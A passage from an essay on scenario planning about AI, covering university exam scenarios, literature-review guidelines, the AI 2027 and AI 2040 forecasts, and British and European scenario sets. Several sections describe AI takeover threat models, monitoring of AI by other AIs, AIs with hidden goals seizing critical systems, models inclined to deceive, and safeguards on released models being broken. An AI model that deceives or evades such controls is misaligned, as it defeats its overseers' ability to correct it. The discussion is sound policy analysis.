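4. The other members reviewed the drafts, and then the participants in a workshop at the University:Future Festival, a higher-education event, reviewed them again. The group revised the scenarios in response.

The results were three stories, about integrity, autonomy and research. The integrity story was followed by a discussion of the three questions, one at a time, covering what the story implied about each, what the question really meant, and what conclusions followed.

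This usefully slowed the group down. For example, the question of whether values take on a new meaning can be about what people at universities now believe or about what they should believe, and a survey could settle only the first. The group did not run a survey because it had neither the time nor the money, and because it wanted to settle its own aims before looking at what the technology had already made normal.

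### Two examinations, played through

In the integrity story, Sarah Kaya teaches information systems and runs a seminar on robotics. Last term several students wrote large parts of their papers with ChatGPT. She could forbid it, but she would rather teach them to use it well, so she asks what the paper was for. She decides that students may prepare with AI but must then present their work in person, without technical help. This works only if a talk is at least as good as a paper at showing what a robotics student should be able to do, and she thinks it is.

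In the cafeteria, Sarah describes her solution to Yago Wagner, a political scientist, who objects that she is just reacting to a new gadget. In his subject, writing is part of what students come to learn. He plans to discuss with his students what writing is good for, then let each of them choose whether to write without AI or to use it and document and comment on how they did so. Sarah asks whether the old problem won't return, since a student could use AI and claim to have written unaided. Yago wonders whether she distrusts her students. Neither persuades the other, but Sarah realises that her solution will not suit every subject.

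Both ideas then face institutional obstacles. Sarah's faculty has to change its examination rules to permit an oral presentation. The university also has to provide a secure AI system that everyone in the seminar can use, or some students would be at a disadvantage. Yago has a harder time because students and colleagues complain that papers written with and without AI are not comparable, so marking them as the same examination may be unlawful. Two of the university's lawyers find a solution for teaching experiments, and the university's management publicly encourages more such experiments.

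The group therefore first recommends that university leaders explain which aims and values still apply, arrange the technical, legal and teaching conditions for examinations with AI, and leave lecturers and students some room to decide. The part about legal conditions comes from the complaint against Yago, which shows that a lecturer cannot offer such a choice on his own authority, however good his reasons, and that someone above him has to make it possible first. Until the complaint, a reader could think that good teaching ideas were enough. The demand for a common AI system likewise comes from Sarah's seminar.

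The same step also exposes a gap, because the story does not describe the lawyers' solution. Another faculty would need that detail most if it wanted to copy Yago. Without it, the complaint might succeed elsewhere, and the group's further advice to give students a choice wherever possible would then fail too. The complaint would not affect Sarah's examination, since all her students take it under the same conditions.

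The lawyers' convenient success is partly due to the group's method. Filipović and colleagues deliberately chose fairly positive futures in which universities make productive use of AI, to show readers how their aims and values might be realised. But a story meant to turn out well may pass over the places where it could go wrong. The autonomy story is better in this respect. A university buys a system called AIvaluate, which tracks students' progress and sends them advice. The students like it until they grasp how much it records, and it emerges during examinations that some now rely on it completely to tell them what they have not understood. After a student breaks into the system and passes the data to a newspaper, the university cancels the contract and sets up a committee of students, lecturers and administrators to approve any future system. A year later it introduces a voluntary assistant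 that monitors nobody. The recommendations to collect as little data as possible and to let committees supervise such purchases have clear grounds, because the reader has seen what happened without them.

The group set its stories in a very near future, and some of the conditions it had assumed became real while it was still working, though it does not say which. This is some evidence that the stories were realistic, although the near future is the easiest to predict. It also shows that scenarios can become outdated. The group needed about 15 months from its first meeting to publication, while the laboratory trial on beginners in biology took about eight from its first session to its paper, not counting the planning. Thought-experimental design is therefore not always quicker than an experiment, but it is easier to revise. A team can change one assumption and work through the consequences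 again in an afternoon, while researchers who want to change the model in a trial have to recruit new participants.

### Guidelines for tools that keep changing

Kitchenham, Pizard and colleagues (2026), in *GUEST*, used thought experiments for a more technical purpose. They are software engineers who specialise in systematic literature reviews, in which researchers search for all studies on a question, select the relevant ones by fixed rules and combine the results. Many researchers now want chatbots to do part of this work, and others publish tests of how well chatbots do it. When Kitchenham and colleagues refereed such tests, they saw serious mistakes. An earlier review of 29 papers had examined how researchers tested language models on selecting studies. Of the papers that used published reviews as the standard of comparison, only one reported choosing reviews that could not have been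 in the model's training data.

They did not want to wait until the field had sorted this out, because bad habits are hard to remove once they are widespread. For example, software engineers adopted a particular measure of error in cost estimates after a textbook recommended it in 1986. Researchers analysed its bias in the early 2000s, but in 2012 colleagues were still complaining that people used it.

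Chatbots make waiting even less attractive, because companies can change a product's safety filters or the way it reads documents daily or even hourly, without telling anyone. In March 2025 the team searched a large database for published guidelines on testing such tools in literature reviews, found none that met its needs, and concluded that it could not answer its question from published research. The team then imagined having to plan, carry out and report such a test itself, and worked out what problems it would meet.

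Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot to pick the relevant studies for a review that appeared in 2022, and its choice closely matches the published list. The list may have been in the chatbot's training data, in which case it could have reproduced the list without judging a single study. Its score would then not show how well it would do on a new review, for which no list exists. The researcher can see this problem without running the test. The same reasoning also suggests a better test. GUEST recommends one in which researchers try out the tool within a new review, compare its output with human work and report how much human effort it required.

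GUEST contains 51 recommendations, of which 31 cover planning, conducting and reporting, and 20 cover particular tasks such as extracting data. Some are for researchers who use AI in a review, and others are for those who test it. For example, GUEST recommends that researchers combine the findings of qualitative studies and judge how far to trust a study themselves, using AI only to check their work.

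It is hard to tell how much of this came from the thought experiments, because Kitchenham and colleagues also drew on existing guidelines, their long experience and two studies of their own with real tools. They say that 28 of the 51 recommendations are general good practice, included so that readers would have everything in one place. They did check the results of their reasoning, by linking the recommendations to failures that empirical studies had reported and comparing them with other recent guidelines. The link to real failures is the better test, since experts who write similar guidelines may share the same blind spots. Kitchenham and colleagues call the recommendations preliminary and expect to change them as the tools and the evidence develop.

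### Whether experts only find what they put in

A sceptic will say that this is expert opinion in the form of a story. The experts decide who acts, what goes wrong and how it ends, so they find in the story what they already believed. Kitchenham and colleagues themselves prefer systematic reviews to ordinary ones because experts are biased, do not know all the literature and make mistakes when they combine findings. Experts are unlikely to lose these faults when they imagine scenarios.

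Filipović and colleagues concede much of this. They say that they chose their values and built them into the integrity story, so the question of whether values should change hardly arises in it. Integrity and authorship still matter at the end because the authors wanted them to. The list of members also includes no students, though some may have attended the workshop. Students might have told the story of the two examinations differently.

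One reply is that authors do not always know the result in advance. Reinmann describes a range, from cases where the conclusion is fixed before the writing begins to cases where it emerges during the writing. She did not know where the avatar story would lead when she began it, and she reports that writing it gave her new insights as a lecturer. Readers have only her word for this, and a writer may be surprised by an ending she was heading toward from the start.

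The working group's example is easier to check because its paper records where the group changed its mind. The group first asked how responsible use of AI could strengthen a university's values. After the play-through, it decided that this was a poor question, because everyone repeated the phrase "responsible use" without defining it and the question assumed that the values were worth strengthening. The group instead asked what a university must do to build, develop or preserve certain aims and values if there are convincing reasons for them, whether with AI, because of it or in spite of it.

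The group also noticed that its story covered only students who hand their work over to a machine, and not lecturers who do the same, for example by letting AI mark papers. It therefore recommended that lecturers and students agree on who is responsible for what at every stage, from setting the task to giving the mark. The members may well have already held a view like this, but playing through the scenario at least made them see that they had left it out.

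Another reply is that scenarios let readers test an expert's reasoning. If she simply announces that universities should keep their human tutors, readers have little to go on except her reputation. A published scenario lays out the steps, so a reader can reject one and see whether the conclusion still holds. Reinmann says that this turns readers into researchers. She invites them to write another ending to the avatar story, in which people and machines stay in balance and the university expands its student tutoring. Anyone who tries this will have to decide who pays for the tutors when the avatars are cheaper, which is a much better question to argue about than whether AI is good for students.

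The working group argues that anyone who judges a new technology, even without using a scenario, already has some idea of where it will lead, often one that is too hopeful or too gloomy. Writing a scenario at least puts that idea on paper, where colleagues can object to it.

None of these replies makes an expert's assumptions true, but changing the assumptions one at a time, including the values, can show how much depends on them. Filipović and colleagues recommend doing this and sketch one such change without fully working it out. Suppose that universities stop thinking of a text as having a human author, and accept that people and machines write together and that nobody can separate their contributions. Sarah would then have little reason to make her students speak without technical help, and might mark how well they work with the machine. Yago's students would not have to choose between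 two kinds of paper. But somebody would still have to rewrite the examination rules and make sure that every student had access to a suitable system, and the changes would probably be larger than before. The advice to prepare the legal and technical conditions therefore holds whichever view of authorship a university takes. The examination without aids depends on the old view, so a faculty that adopts such an examination should be ready to defend that view.

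## The case for writing out one future in detail

The AI Futures Project, an American research nonprofit, writes long stories that span years and change nearly everything about the world, whereas Filipović and colleagues wrote short ones about the near future that left most of it as it is. The project's executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work on scenarios at OpenAI. He and his colleagues believe that writing a single concrete, dated story exposes gaps that are hidden in an abstract argument, because the writer has to decide what happens next. They have used the method twice, once to make predictions and once to make recommendations.

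### How the team wrote *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025, and its readers include JD Vance, the US vice president, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In 2027 the company's AI systems take over its research and improve themselves so fast that they soon become superintelligent, which Kokotajlo defines as better than the best people at everything, and also faster and cheaper. When OpenBrain's staff begin to doubt their newest system, a Chinese rival is two months behind, so stopping would mean giving up the lead.

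The team described the first few months, then what would follow, and continued until it reached an ending. Then it scrapped the draft and started again. Kokotajlo told the legal website Lawfare that each step was the team's best guess at what would most likely happen next, which makes *AI 2027* a forecast as well as a scenario. The story ended in human extinction, so the team added a second branch in which OpenBrain goes back to an older, safer system. This branch shows that a better outcome is possible in principle, but the team did not offer it as a plan.

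The team also ran about 25 exercises in which people played governments and companies, collected comments from more than 100 people, and published separate estimates of how fast computing power would grow and how soon AI could replace a programmer. A general claim such as "AI will speed up AI research" leaves open how much faster the research goes, who may use the systems, and what a rival does when it finds out. Anyone who writes the story month by month has to answer all three questions.

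A story can give each event only one date, though, and that date can hide a disagreement. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's guide to the team's work, reports what its members believed when they finished *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI with general human abilities would exist by 2028. For his coauthors, the year with even odds ranged from 2031 to 2035. All of these years are later than the one in the title.

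The quantitative models behind the dates were also weaker than they looked. In June 2025 a physicist who writes online as titotal criticized the one used to predict when AI could replace a programmer. It tracked the length of the tasks that AI could complete, and in one version each doubling of that length took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the second takes 4.5, the third takes about four, and even infinitely many doublings take only 50 months in total (5 ÷ 0.1). The model therefore reaches tasks of any length in just over four years, almost regardless of what AI can do at the start. Such a curve needs strong evidence, and a few years of data could not distinguish it from slower ones.

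The team justified the curve by arguing that somebody who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one. But it accepted some of titotal's criticisms, corrected the calculation and later replaced the model with one that forecast the full automation of programming several years further out. One defence of the scenario was that the team's views had never rested on the model, which had served more as a check. That may well be true, but it would mean that readers who trusted the date because of the simulation did so for the wrong reason.

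The date matters less to the chain of decisions. In August 2026, the team estimated that events were moving at about 70 to 90% of the pace in the story. If a real company reached OpenBrain's position in 2031 with a rival two months behind, its managers would still have to choose between using an AI they did not trust and losing their lead.

### Scenario scrutiny

In October 2025 the AI Futures Project proposed the same discipline for policy in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. It challenged anyone with a proposal to write a plausible, detailed scenario in which the proposal makes the world better. At each step the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning nobody in the story could serve their own interests better by acting differently. If somebody could, the writer has to explain why they don't, or change the story. Then the writer varies the assumptions,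 for example by supposing that the head of the leading company secretly wants to be a dictator. If the proposal fails, the writer repairs it and goes through the story again.

Some people propose that governments respond to job losses from AI as they did to earlier automation, by retraining workers. They need a scenario in which AI takes over office work and retraining helps. Accountants and programmers might learn a trade, or move into jobs where customers want a human. But are there enough such jobs, and how long will automated researchers need to build robots for the manual ones? The scenario fails at this point, because people are retraining for jobs that AI is about to take as well.

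The October article concludes that retraining is a bad proposal, but the team's later plan includes a fix, in which the government charges fees for computing power and robots and pays every adult an income whether or not they have a job. This is necessary only if capable robots arrive soon. If they took another twenty years, retraining would keep many workers employed until they retire. Playing the scenario through at least shows that the dispute about retraining depends on how soon capable robots will arrive, which people can investigate.

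The second example comes from the team's own drafts. The team wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had a system that could outperform the best programmers. If the pause held, both countries could stop racing and spend the time on safety. However, each would gain by secretly carrying on, and neither could check on the other, because much of the technology for verifying such an agreement did not exist. This made the signing implausible, so the team added a crash programme to develop that technology earlier in the story. The revision also changed what the team wanted governments to do now, since verification research is useful only if it starts years before the negotiations.

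A proposal can also be workable in a scenario without changing what happens. If Congress had made AI companies strictly liable for the harm they cause, OpenBrain in *AI 2027* would still have to choose between trusting a system it has doubts about and letting its rival overtake it. The threat of a lawsuit would hardly affect that choice. Someone more worried about criminals misusing AI would reply that this is the wrong scenario, because in theirs the courts still function and companies fear them. The AI Futures Project accepts this answer, and also accepts that a modest measure need not save the world by itself. But it asks the measure's supporters to find a scenario in which the measure matters, and then to consider how much they had to distort the story to get that result.

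One reader objected to the idea of equilibrium because political leaders often act out of pride or on a whim. The procedure lets a writer have a president act against his country's interests, as long as the story explains why. But a plan is poor if it needs a leader to be irrational in just the right way.

A policy can pass this test and still be bad. The team compares the test to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which lets the client reject impossible designs but isn't enough to win the contract. A policymaker should also want the policy to work in other plausible futures, because even the most likely single scenario may be quite unlikely.

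### Working forwards and working backwards

*AI 2027* starts in the present and works forward to whatever outcome seems most likely. In backcasting, a planner instead describes a desirable future and works back to the present, asking at each stage what must already be in place. John Robinson, a Canadian researcher, proposed the term in 1982 for planning energy policy.

The biology department could work backwards from a goal in an afternoon. It wants the students who graduate in 2032 to be able to keep a cell culture alive without smart glasses. That requires an unaided examination by 2031, regular practice from 2030, and demonstrators who still have their jobs, so the department must protect the demonstrators' hours in the next budget. The staff saw how they might lose those hours when they worked forwards from the glasses. Working backwards shows them when they have to act, but not whether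 the person who controls the budget will agree.

The AI Futures Project's second big scenario, *AI 2040*, combines forward and backward reasoning. Published in July 2026 with the subtitle *Plan A*, it is a recommendation rather than a prediction. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the American government makes only good decisions in the scenario, while everyone else behaves as they naturally would, including cheating when it benefits them. The team therefore chose the government's decisions and predicted everyone else's. When a good outcome required something that was missing, such as verification technology, the team worked backwards and added it to the scenario.

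### From 2030 to 2040

The team assumes that without the plan, superintelligence would arrive in about 2030. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, chose that year because he thought there was about an even chance of superintelligence arriving by then. Kokotajlo expects it sooner.

In the story, Congress passes a law in 2027 that makes AI companies more open but changes little. AI then dominates the 2028 presidential election. In 2029 the new president proposes a deal to China, which accepts because it is losing the race and fears what the United States might do with superintelligence. Neither country trusts the other, so the deal relies on counting the specialised chips used to train advanced models. Training takes huge numbers of these chips, only a few factories make them, and the data centres that house them are too large to hide. Owners and suppliers publish their large purchases and sales,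 and each country sends inspectors to the other. By the end of the year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of the relevant computing power. Meanwhile, nobody may train a new model, but companies can keep running the ones they have.

Development resumes in 2030 under four principles, which Kokotajlo set out for Rodriguez and Cox (2026) of the podcast *80,000 Hours*:

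1. Countries buy time by preventing AI from improving itself at full speed.
2. Companies publish almost everything about how they train their models, though conversations with customers stay private.
3. More companies and countries catch up with the leaders, so that no small group controls the best AI.
4. Countries keep the progress reversible, so that a breakdown of the deal would leave nobody much closer to superintelligence than before.

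The last principle leads regulators to prefer progress from bigger data centres over progress from better algorithms, because people can switch off or destroy a data centre but can't recall a leaked algorithm. To make the threat of destruction credible, China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where the other country could easily reach them.

By 2035 AI equals the best human experts in every field, and development pauses again. Companies keep these systems in guarded data centres, monitored by other AIs and by people, and use them to work on alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the aims people intended. Regulators begin to allow superintelligence in 2040, once they are convinced the problem is solved.

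Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons not to wait past 2040. Arms agreements rarely last, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026 after Russia had suspended it. A secret project using hidden chips might produce dangerous AI after a little more than a decade. Algorithms also improve, so a university's computers might one day be enough to produce it. 2040 is therefore a compromise between these dangers and the time that alignment research needs. The team says it would recommend going more slowly if the research took longer.

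### The plans it competes with

The story reaches a fork in 2029, and the team sketches where the other roads lead. Eli Lifland, one of the six authors, also estimated how each plan would turn out if the United States tried it from early 2029. Hamamoto reports these figures:

| Plan | What happens | Time from automated programming to AI that could seize control | Chance of avoiding such a takeover | Chance that the plan happens |
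|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China slow down together and check on each other | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | The United States sabotages China's programme and spends the longer lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C, with regulation | American rules buy a few months for safety | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C, without regulation | The leading company gives up part of its lead for safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
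| D | Companies race at almost full speed | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |
| S | Countries halt the development of more capable AI indefinitely | No estimate | No estimate | No separate estimate |

The middle columns are Lifland's estimates, and the last shows the range among five of the authors. All five think the most likely is Plan D, which is roughly what companies do now. Lifland says he has little confidence in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D.

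The risk estimates are imprecise. When Greenblatt (2025) described an earlier version of Plan A, with ten years for safety work, he put the risk of a takeover at 7%. He later became one of the six authors, whose individual estimates for the published plan range from 19 to 30%. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the risk of total catastrophe was about 15%. Some of the variation must come from differences in the question, but a five-point difference is still too small to decide between two plans. The people who drew up Plan A also estimated its risks themselves.

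Plan S is the closest competitor. The team says it might be better than Plan A, but expects a halt to collapse within about a decade and the race to begin again with little progress on alignment. Plan A is also fragile. In the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a survey of reactions by the blogger Zvi, a team member put the chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously weaken before 2040 at about 50%, and the chance that a secret project would reach the level of top experts undetected by then at only about 10%.

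The choice between A and S therefore depends largely on what is left when a deal collapses. Plan A would leave behind years of safety research with capable AI, but also far more computing power. The AI researcher Tom Davidson calls this power "dry tinder", because companies could quickly redirect it to the race. The team's answer relies on the data centres in Canada and Mongolia, and works only if someone destroys them in time. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the team suggests that someone write a version that limits computing power instead of algorithms.

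### New algorithms

Some readers think Plan A's safeguards are misplaced. In an online discussion of the plan started by the AI Futures Project, one reader argued that researchers may discover a method so efficient that superhuman AI can run on modest hardware. Inspectors in giant data centres would then be watching the wrong machines. Since Plan A requires companies to publish their research, it might even spread the discovery. He wanted governments to restrict what researchers may tell each other, as they do with nuclear weapons, and to admit only people with security clearance.

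Kokotajlo replied that this was a tougher version of Plan A or Plan S. He thought it would have some benefits, but that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI and are generally bad for the usual reasons. He was open to such restrictions if there were the political will and a way to limit the harm. Another participant pointed out that Plan A does include measures to slow research on algorithms, so the objection is partly about how strong those measures are.

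Playing through the critic's stricter proposal reveals a problem he had not solved. If American and Chinese officials sit in each other's laboratories, as he suggested, and somebody finds the efficient method, both governments will know it, and each can run it in secret on a few machines. The deal would then hold only if both were too frightened to use the method. When a participant raised this, the critic conceded that he still expected disaster within a few years, and that the restrictions were mainly meant to delay the discovery. They do not replace the chip deal, which fails with or without them once small computers are enough.

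Another reader raised a more practical doubt, about whether regulators could slow algorithmic progress at all, and answered the team with a story. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a way to make its chatbot smoother to use. Academics write to the American regulator that the model also seems smarter. The regulator has 200 staff and is busy with complaints about bias and about a floating data centre that harms fish. By the time it has talked to its Indian counterpart, companies in Europe and America have copied the method. Months later, a test suggests that the new models may be more inclined to deceive, and the president has to decide whether to threaten other countries over an obscure score. The reader concluded that regulators could not slow progress by more than half. He would rather dismantle the whole supply chain of chips, factories and chipmaking machines, because these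 are physical objects.

His story has jokes in it, but it shows that the team needs a regulator to recognise a dangerous advance before everyone has copied it, which might not happen. He was using scenario scrutiny, the team's own invention, to test their plan. The reply added another step to the story. In a world with no other advanced chips, a secret project with 100,000 of them could give a government a decisive advantage, but in Plan A the project would be tiny compared with the legal data centres. The reader thought spies would probably find such a project, and neither side could settle the matter.

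The team had hoped that compulsory publication would itself slow research, because a company gains less from a discovery it has to share. But many researchers like to publish, and that motive has long driven academic science. When this point came up on a podcast, Romeo Dean, who led the work on verification, conceded that regulation would have to do most of the slowing. The plan therefore depends more on the overworked regulator than a reader might think.

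### Whether authors can make any plan succeed

Séb Krier, who used to advise the British government on AI, objected more generally that it isn't very hard to design a scenario that subtly favours one outcome, and that the amount of detail can make the result seem more coherent than it is. He added that such stories mix up what is true, what will happen and what ought to happen. He would rather governments kept their options open and proceeded by trial and error.

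The team answered in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that a coherent scenario is very hard to design. It had often written up an idea that seemed good, found that it contradicted another part of the plan, and had to choose between the two. The missing verification technology is one example. But requiring consistency rules out only some scenarios, and the team could still choose a consistent one in which China agrees.

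That agreement is one of the weakest steps. The deal suits China because it stops the United States from pulling further ahead. But some respondents in Zvi's survey thought that China would accept nothing less than equality, while America would insist on staying in front. If both claims are right, even a wise president could not find a deal. The team can point out that enemies have made surprising agreements before, and Kokotajlo compares the plan to US-Soviet cooperation in the Second World War. But those two countries already had a common enemy that was attacking one of them. In *AI 2040*, the governments must come to see uncontrolled AI as a common enemy before it has done comparable damage.

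Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had criticised drafts of the plan, complained that readers could not tell which optimistic parts were goals and which were predictions. The team admitted that it should have done better and referred readers to a supplement on its assumptions. The distinction matters because a government can decide to fund verification research, but it can't decide whether China will agree or whether AIs will keep a bargain. In 2035, the plan relies partly on deals with AIs that may not share human aims, and *Plan A by AI 2040*, a generally sympathetic review, asks why anyone should expect those systems to keep their word.

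The story's other optimistic parts matter less. In it, the American economy grows by about 50% in 2032, compared with around 3% in a normal year. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that he doubted this could happen outside science fiction. If he is right, the government could not pay citizens an income of about a million dollars by 2035, as it does in the story. But the two countries would still have the same reasons to count chips and limit training, so the central agreement doesn't depend on the growth figures.

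The case for Plan A depends on superintelligence being close. Zvi, who largely accepts the team's premise, says that adopting the plan would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050. Governments would have restricted a useful technology and taken new powers over research to prevent something that was not about to happen. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, also sees future AI capabilities as the central question. The scenario's detail about inspectors and data centres can't answer that question, because the team assumed an answer from the start.

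Kokotajlo has since told Lawfare he regrets that almost nothing important happens in the story until the deal with China. He thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, because there is demand for that anyway and China is more likely to join a system that already exists. In August 2026 the team published tentative proposals for such rules, including a minimum share of computing power that companies would have to use to serve customers. Writing the events out in order made the omission easy to see, but domestic action had also come to look more realistic, because more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had just called for government help in slowing down.

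The team wants its critics to write out their own plans in as much detail as Plan A. As far as it knows, nobody has done so for Plan S or any other alternative, and it is considering prizes for further research. Until somebody does, readers are comparing 90 pages on Plan A with a few pages on each of its rivals. Writing those rivals out in full might reveal problems as serious as those critics have found in Plan A.

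## The case for comparing several futures

Plan A would be a serious mistake if superintelligence turned out to be decades away, and even Plan A says a policy should work in other plausible futures too. Many planners start from this aim, describing several contrasting futures, usually without saying which is most likely, and looking for a course of action that does reasonably well in all of them.

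Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group, bases its case for comparing several futures on the poor record of prediction. In a large survey, AI experts gave very different answers to the same questions, and their answers changed with the wording. In a 2019 tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus, predictions about AI did only slightly better than chance, although an analysis of other AI questions on the site was more favorable. In another tournament, specialists and people with excellent forecasting records debated the risk of human extinction from AI for months, but their estimates did not converge.

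Some things about AI, such as the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index a few months ahead, are easier to predict than others. But a ministry planning for 2030 also has to guess who will control the best models, how much those models will cost and how far people will let them act alone. It has no trend line for any of these.

### Building a set of futures

Planners begin with critical uncertainties, factors that strongly shape the future and whose outcomes nobody knows. They combine the possible outcomes, discard combinations that make no sense, and write a narrative for each future they keep.

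The biology department could do this with two uncertainties: whether the smart glasses become reliable and whether hospitals allow them. Together these give four futures. The staff might drop the one in which hospitals allow glasses that keep failing, because hospitals would soon stop allowing them. They could then write a page on each of the other three and check whether an unaided examination makes sense in all of them.

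The number of futures grows quickly with more factors. Convergence Analysis gives several examples. Two factors with three outcomes each produce nine futures, which a person can work through by hand. Hua and Belfield's study of European competition law had 486 combinations, and they examined most of their factors separately. Kilian and colleagues listed 14 factors with 15,116,544 combinations. They surveyed experts and used a computer to find four clusters in the answers.

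Looking at each factor separately is easier but can mislead. Someone might want powerful AI to arrive later, to leave more time for safety research. But if AI is easy to make safe, the same person might want it sooner, to get the benefits earlier. She would notice this only by considering the timing of AI and the difficulty of making it safe together.

### Five futures for the British government

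The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is a set of five futures for use across the British government. The office made its first set in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts. It chose five critical uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. It then checked every outcome against every other and found that 13 combinations were consistent. The experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative, and the office turned those into narratives.

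For the 2026 edition, the office rewrote all the narratives but made only small changes to the uncertainties. It made job losses a sixth uncertainty, separate from the use of AI, because a company can use a lot of AI without cutting jobs. The other five are how capable AI becomes, how many companies and countries have access to the best models, how secure AI is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. The office scores each from 1 to 5. The scale covers only what is plausible by 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI much better than today's.

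| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | What else happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of mental tasks | Organisations give AI little freedom to act, few jobs disappear, and defences contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | The same | Models that anyone can download nearly match the best, and attackers outpace defenders |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most mental tasks | People stay involved in most work, new jobs appear, and allies agree on safety standards |
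| Transformation Economy | The same | AI replaces large numbers of office workers, and most of the profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at nearly all mental tasks | Countries race, and AI systems with hidden goals gain control of critical systems |

The capability score is 1 in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, yet criminals do far more damage in Open Frontier. A ministry that prepared only for different levels of capability would miss this difference.

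Suppose the ministry wants to run a public service on an American company's model. In Open Frontier, it could move to one of many competitors if the price rose. In Transformation Economy, Britain depends heavily on the United States, and moving might be difficult. The ministry could therefore require now that the service be able to run on another company's model. This would cost something in every future, but it would matter most in the one where the ministry has the least bargaining power.

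The office left any action by the British government out of the scenarios so that officials can add a policy of their own and see what it changes. Its warning that AI could cause serious, perhaps existential, harm without government intervention is therefore about what might happen if Britain does nothing. The scenarios do not show that any particular intervention would help. To find out, officials have to play the policy through in each future and ask who would resist it and whether it would arrive in time.

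### What planners discard

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published another set, *The future of AI*, in July 2025. Its five scenarios, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, each have two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in whether using AI to automate AI research leads to rapid progress, and in whether one developer dominates or several compete.

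CFG started with 25 factors that could change an important decision about AI and cut them to nine. It dropped factors that matter mainly through their effect on another factor, such as a worldwide recession, which would leave AI companies short of money. It also dropped factors that are mainly consequences of others, such as job losses. It turned the remaining nine into yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. Together, these have 512 possible sets of answers (2⁹).

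The team narrowed down the 512 futures by finding pairs and triplets of answers that did not fit together and discarding every future that contained one. For instance, it thought the United States and China would not start an all-out race unless AI could speed up its own development. It sorted the remaining futures into about ten groups, wrote a year-by-year story for each, and asked 20 outside experts for comments. In the early drafts, the arms race always ended in open conflict. Some experts thought the rivals might settle into a long standoff instead, so the team wrote both endings.

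The rules for discarding futures can greatly affect the result. CFG left out futures in which anyone can download very powerful models but large-scale misuse does not follow. It says that such futures are plausible, but that misuse is more relevant to policymakers and the list had to stay short. A minister using the set to judge a ban on publishing such models would therefore not see the case that most favours openness.

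Another rule seems to contain a mistake. It says that, without an international agreement, no developer can be a year ahead of all others while America's lead over China is less than a year. This is true if the developer is American. But if a Chinese company were a year ahead of everyone, America would be behind China, so its lead would be less than a year.

### One beginning and two endings

CFG's Plateau scenario shows how a second ending can help. In early 2027 a fictional company, FrontierAI, stakes its future on an enormous training run. In one ending the new model is only slightly better, and investors lose interest. Useful AI still spreads, partly because models that anyone can download keep prices low.

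In the other ending the run succeeds. Four months later, a rival called OmniAI publishes a model that is about as good, with safeguards to stop people from retraining it for harmful purposes. By December a group of researchers has broken the safeguards, and criminals use uncensored versions to attack small businesses and local governments. Governments then ban the publication of large models, but nobody can remove the copies already online.

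An early ban would prevent many of these attacks in the second ending but might give up cheap AI for nothing in the first. If governments waited for the result of the training run, they would have only the four months between FrontierAI's success and OmniAI's release to write and pass a law. They would do better to prepare the law in advance and decide what test result would bring it into force. Someone who read only one ending would probably just argue for or against the ban.

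### Separate scenarios for society

The British and CFG scenarios focus mainly on AI and the companies and countries that develop it. In *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024) argue that planners should describe the surrounding society separately, because it may change as much as the technology.

Virmajoki and Laakkonen's main illustration is a thought experiment about the atomic bomb. The United States first used the bomb at the end of a world war, and an arms race with the Soviet Union followed. They imagine that physicists had made the necessary discoveries earlier and several countries had built the bomb in the 1930s, amid mass unemployment and the rise of dictatorships. Germany or Japan might have used it to threaten their neighbours, or fear of it might have prevented the Second World War. They do not claim to know which, but want to show that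 even someone who understood the physics perfectly would have needed to know what kind of world the bomb would arrive in.

In the "dual approach", a team writes one set of scenarios for AI and another for its setting, which may be the whole world or a single organisation. The team then "injects" each AI scenario into each setting and considers what would happen.

They try this on research that crosses the boundaries between academic disciplines. The technology is software that sorts publications into groups without anyone defining the groups first. It could notice that a biologist and an economist are working on the same problem under different names. Its effect depends on the university:

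| | The university keeps disciplines apart | The university encourages work across disciplines |
|---|---|---|
| **Advanced software** | Few researchers use it, and little changes | Collaboration speeds up and new fields emerge, but researchers may rely too much on the software |
| **No advanced software** | The existing boundaries harden | Collaboration grows more slowly, because researchers have to find partners themselves |

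Virmajoki and Laakkonen add detail from Salmela and colleagues' study of a university that moved some of its money to projects involving several departments. This caused disputes about funding, the division of work and publications. The software could suggest suitable teams and journals, but it could not create more money or help a young researcher whose department promotes people only for publishing within their own discipline.

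Virmajoki and Laakkonen do not spell it out, but the table supports recommending that a university with a limited budget change its promotion rules before it buys the software. Encouraging collaboration does some good with or without the software, while the software does little good unless the university encourages collaboration. None of the four outcomes is surprising, and the example has only one technology and one institutional change. But a university that asked only how good the software would become might well buy it first.

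### From scenarios to recommendations in Ottawa

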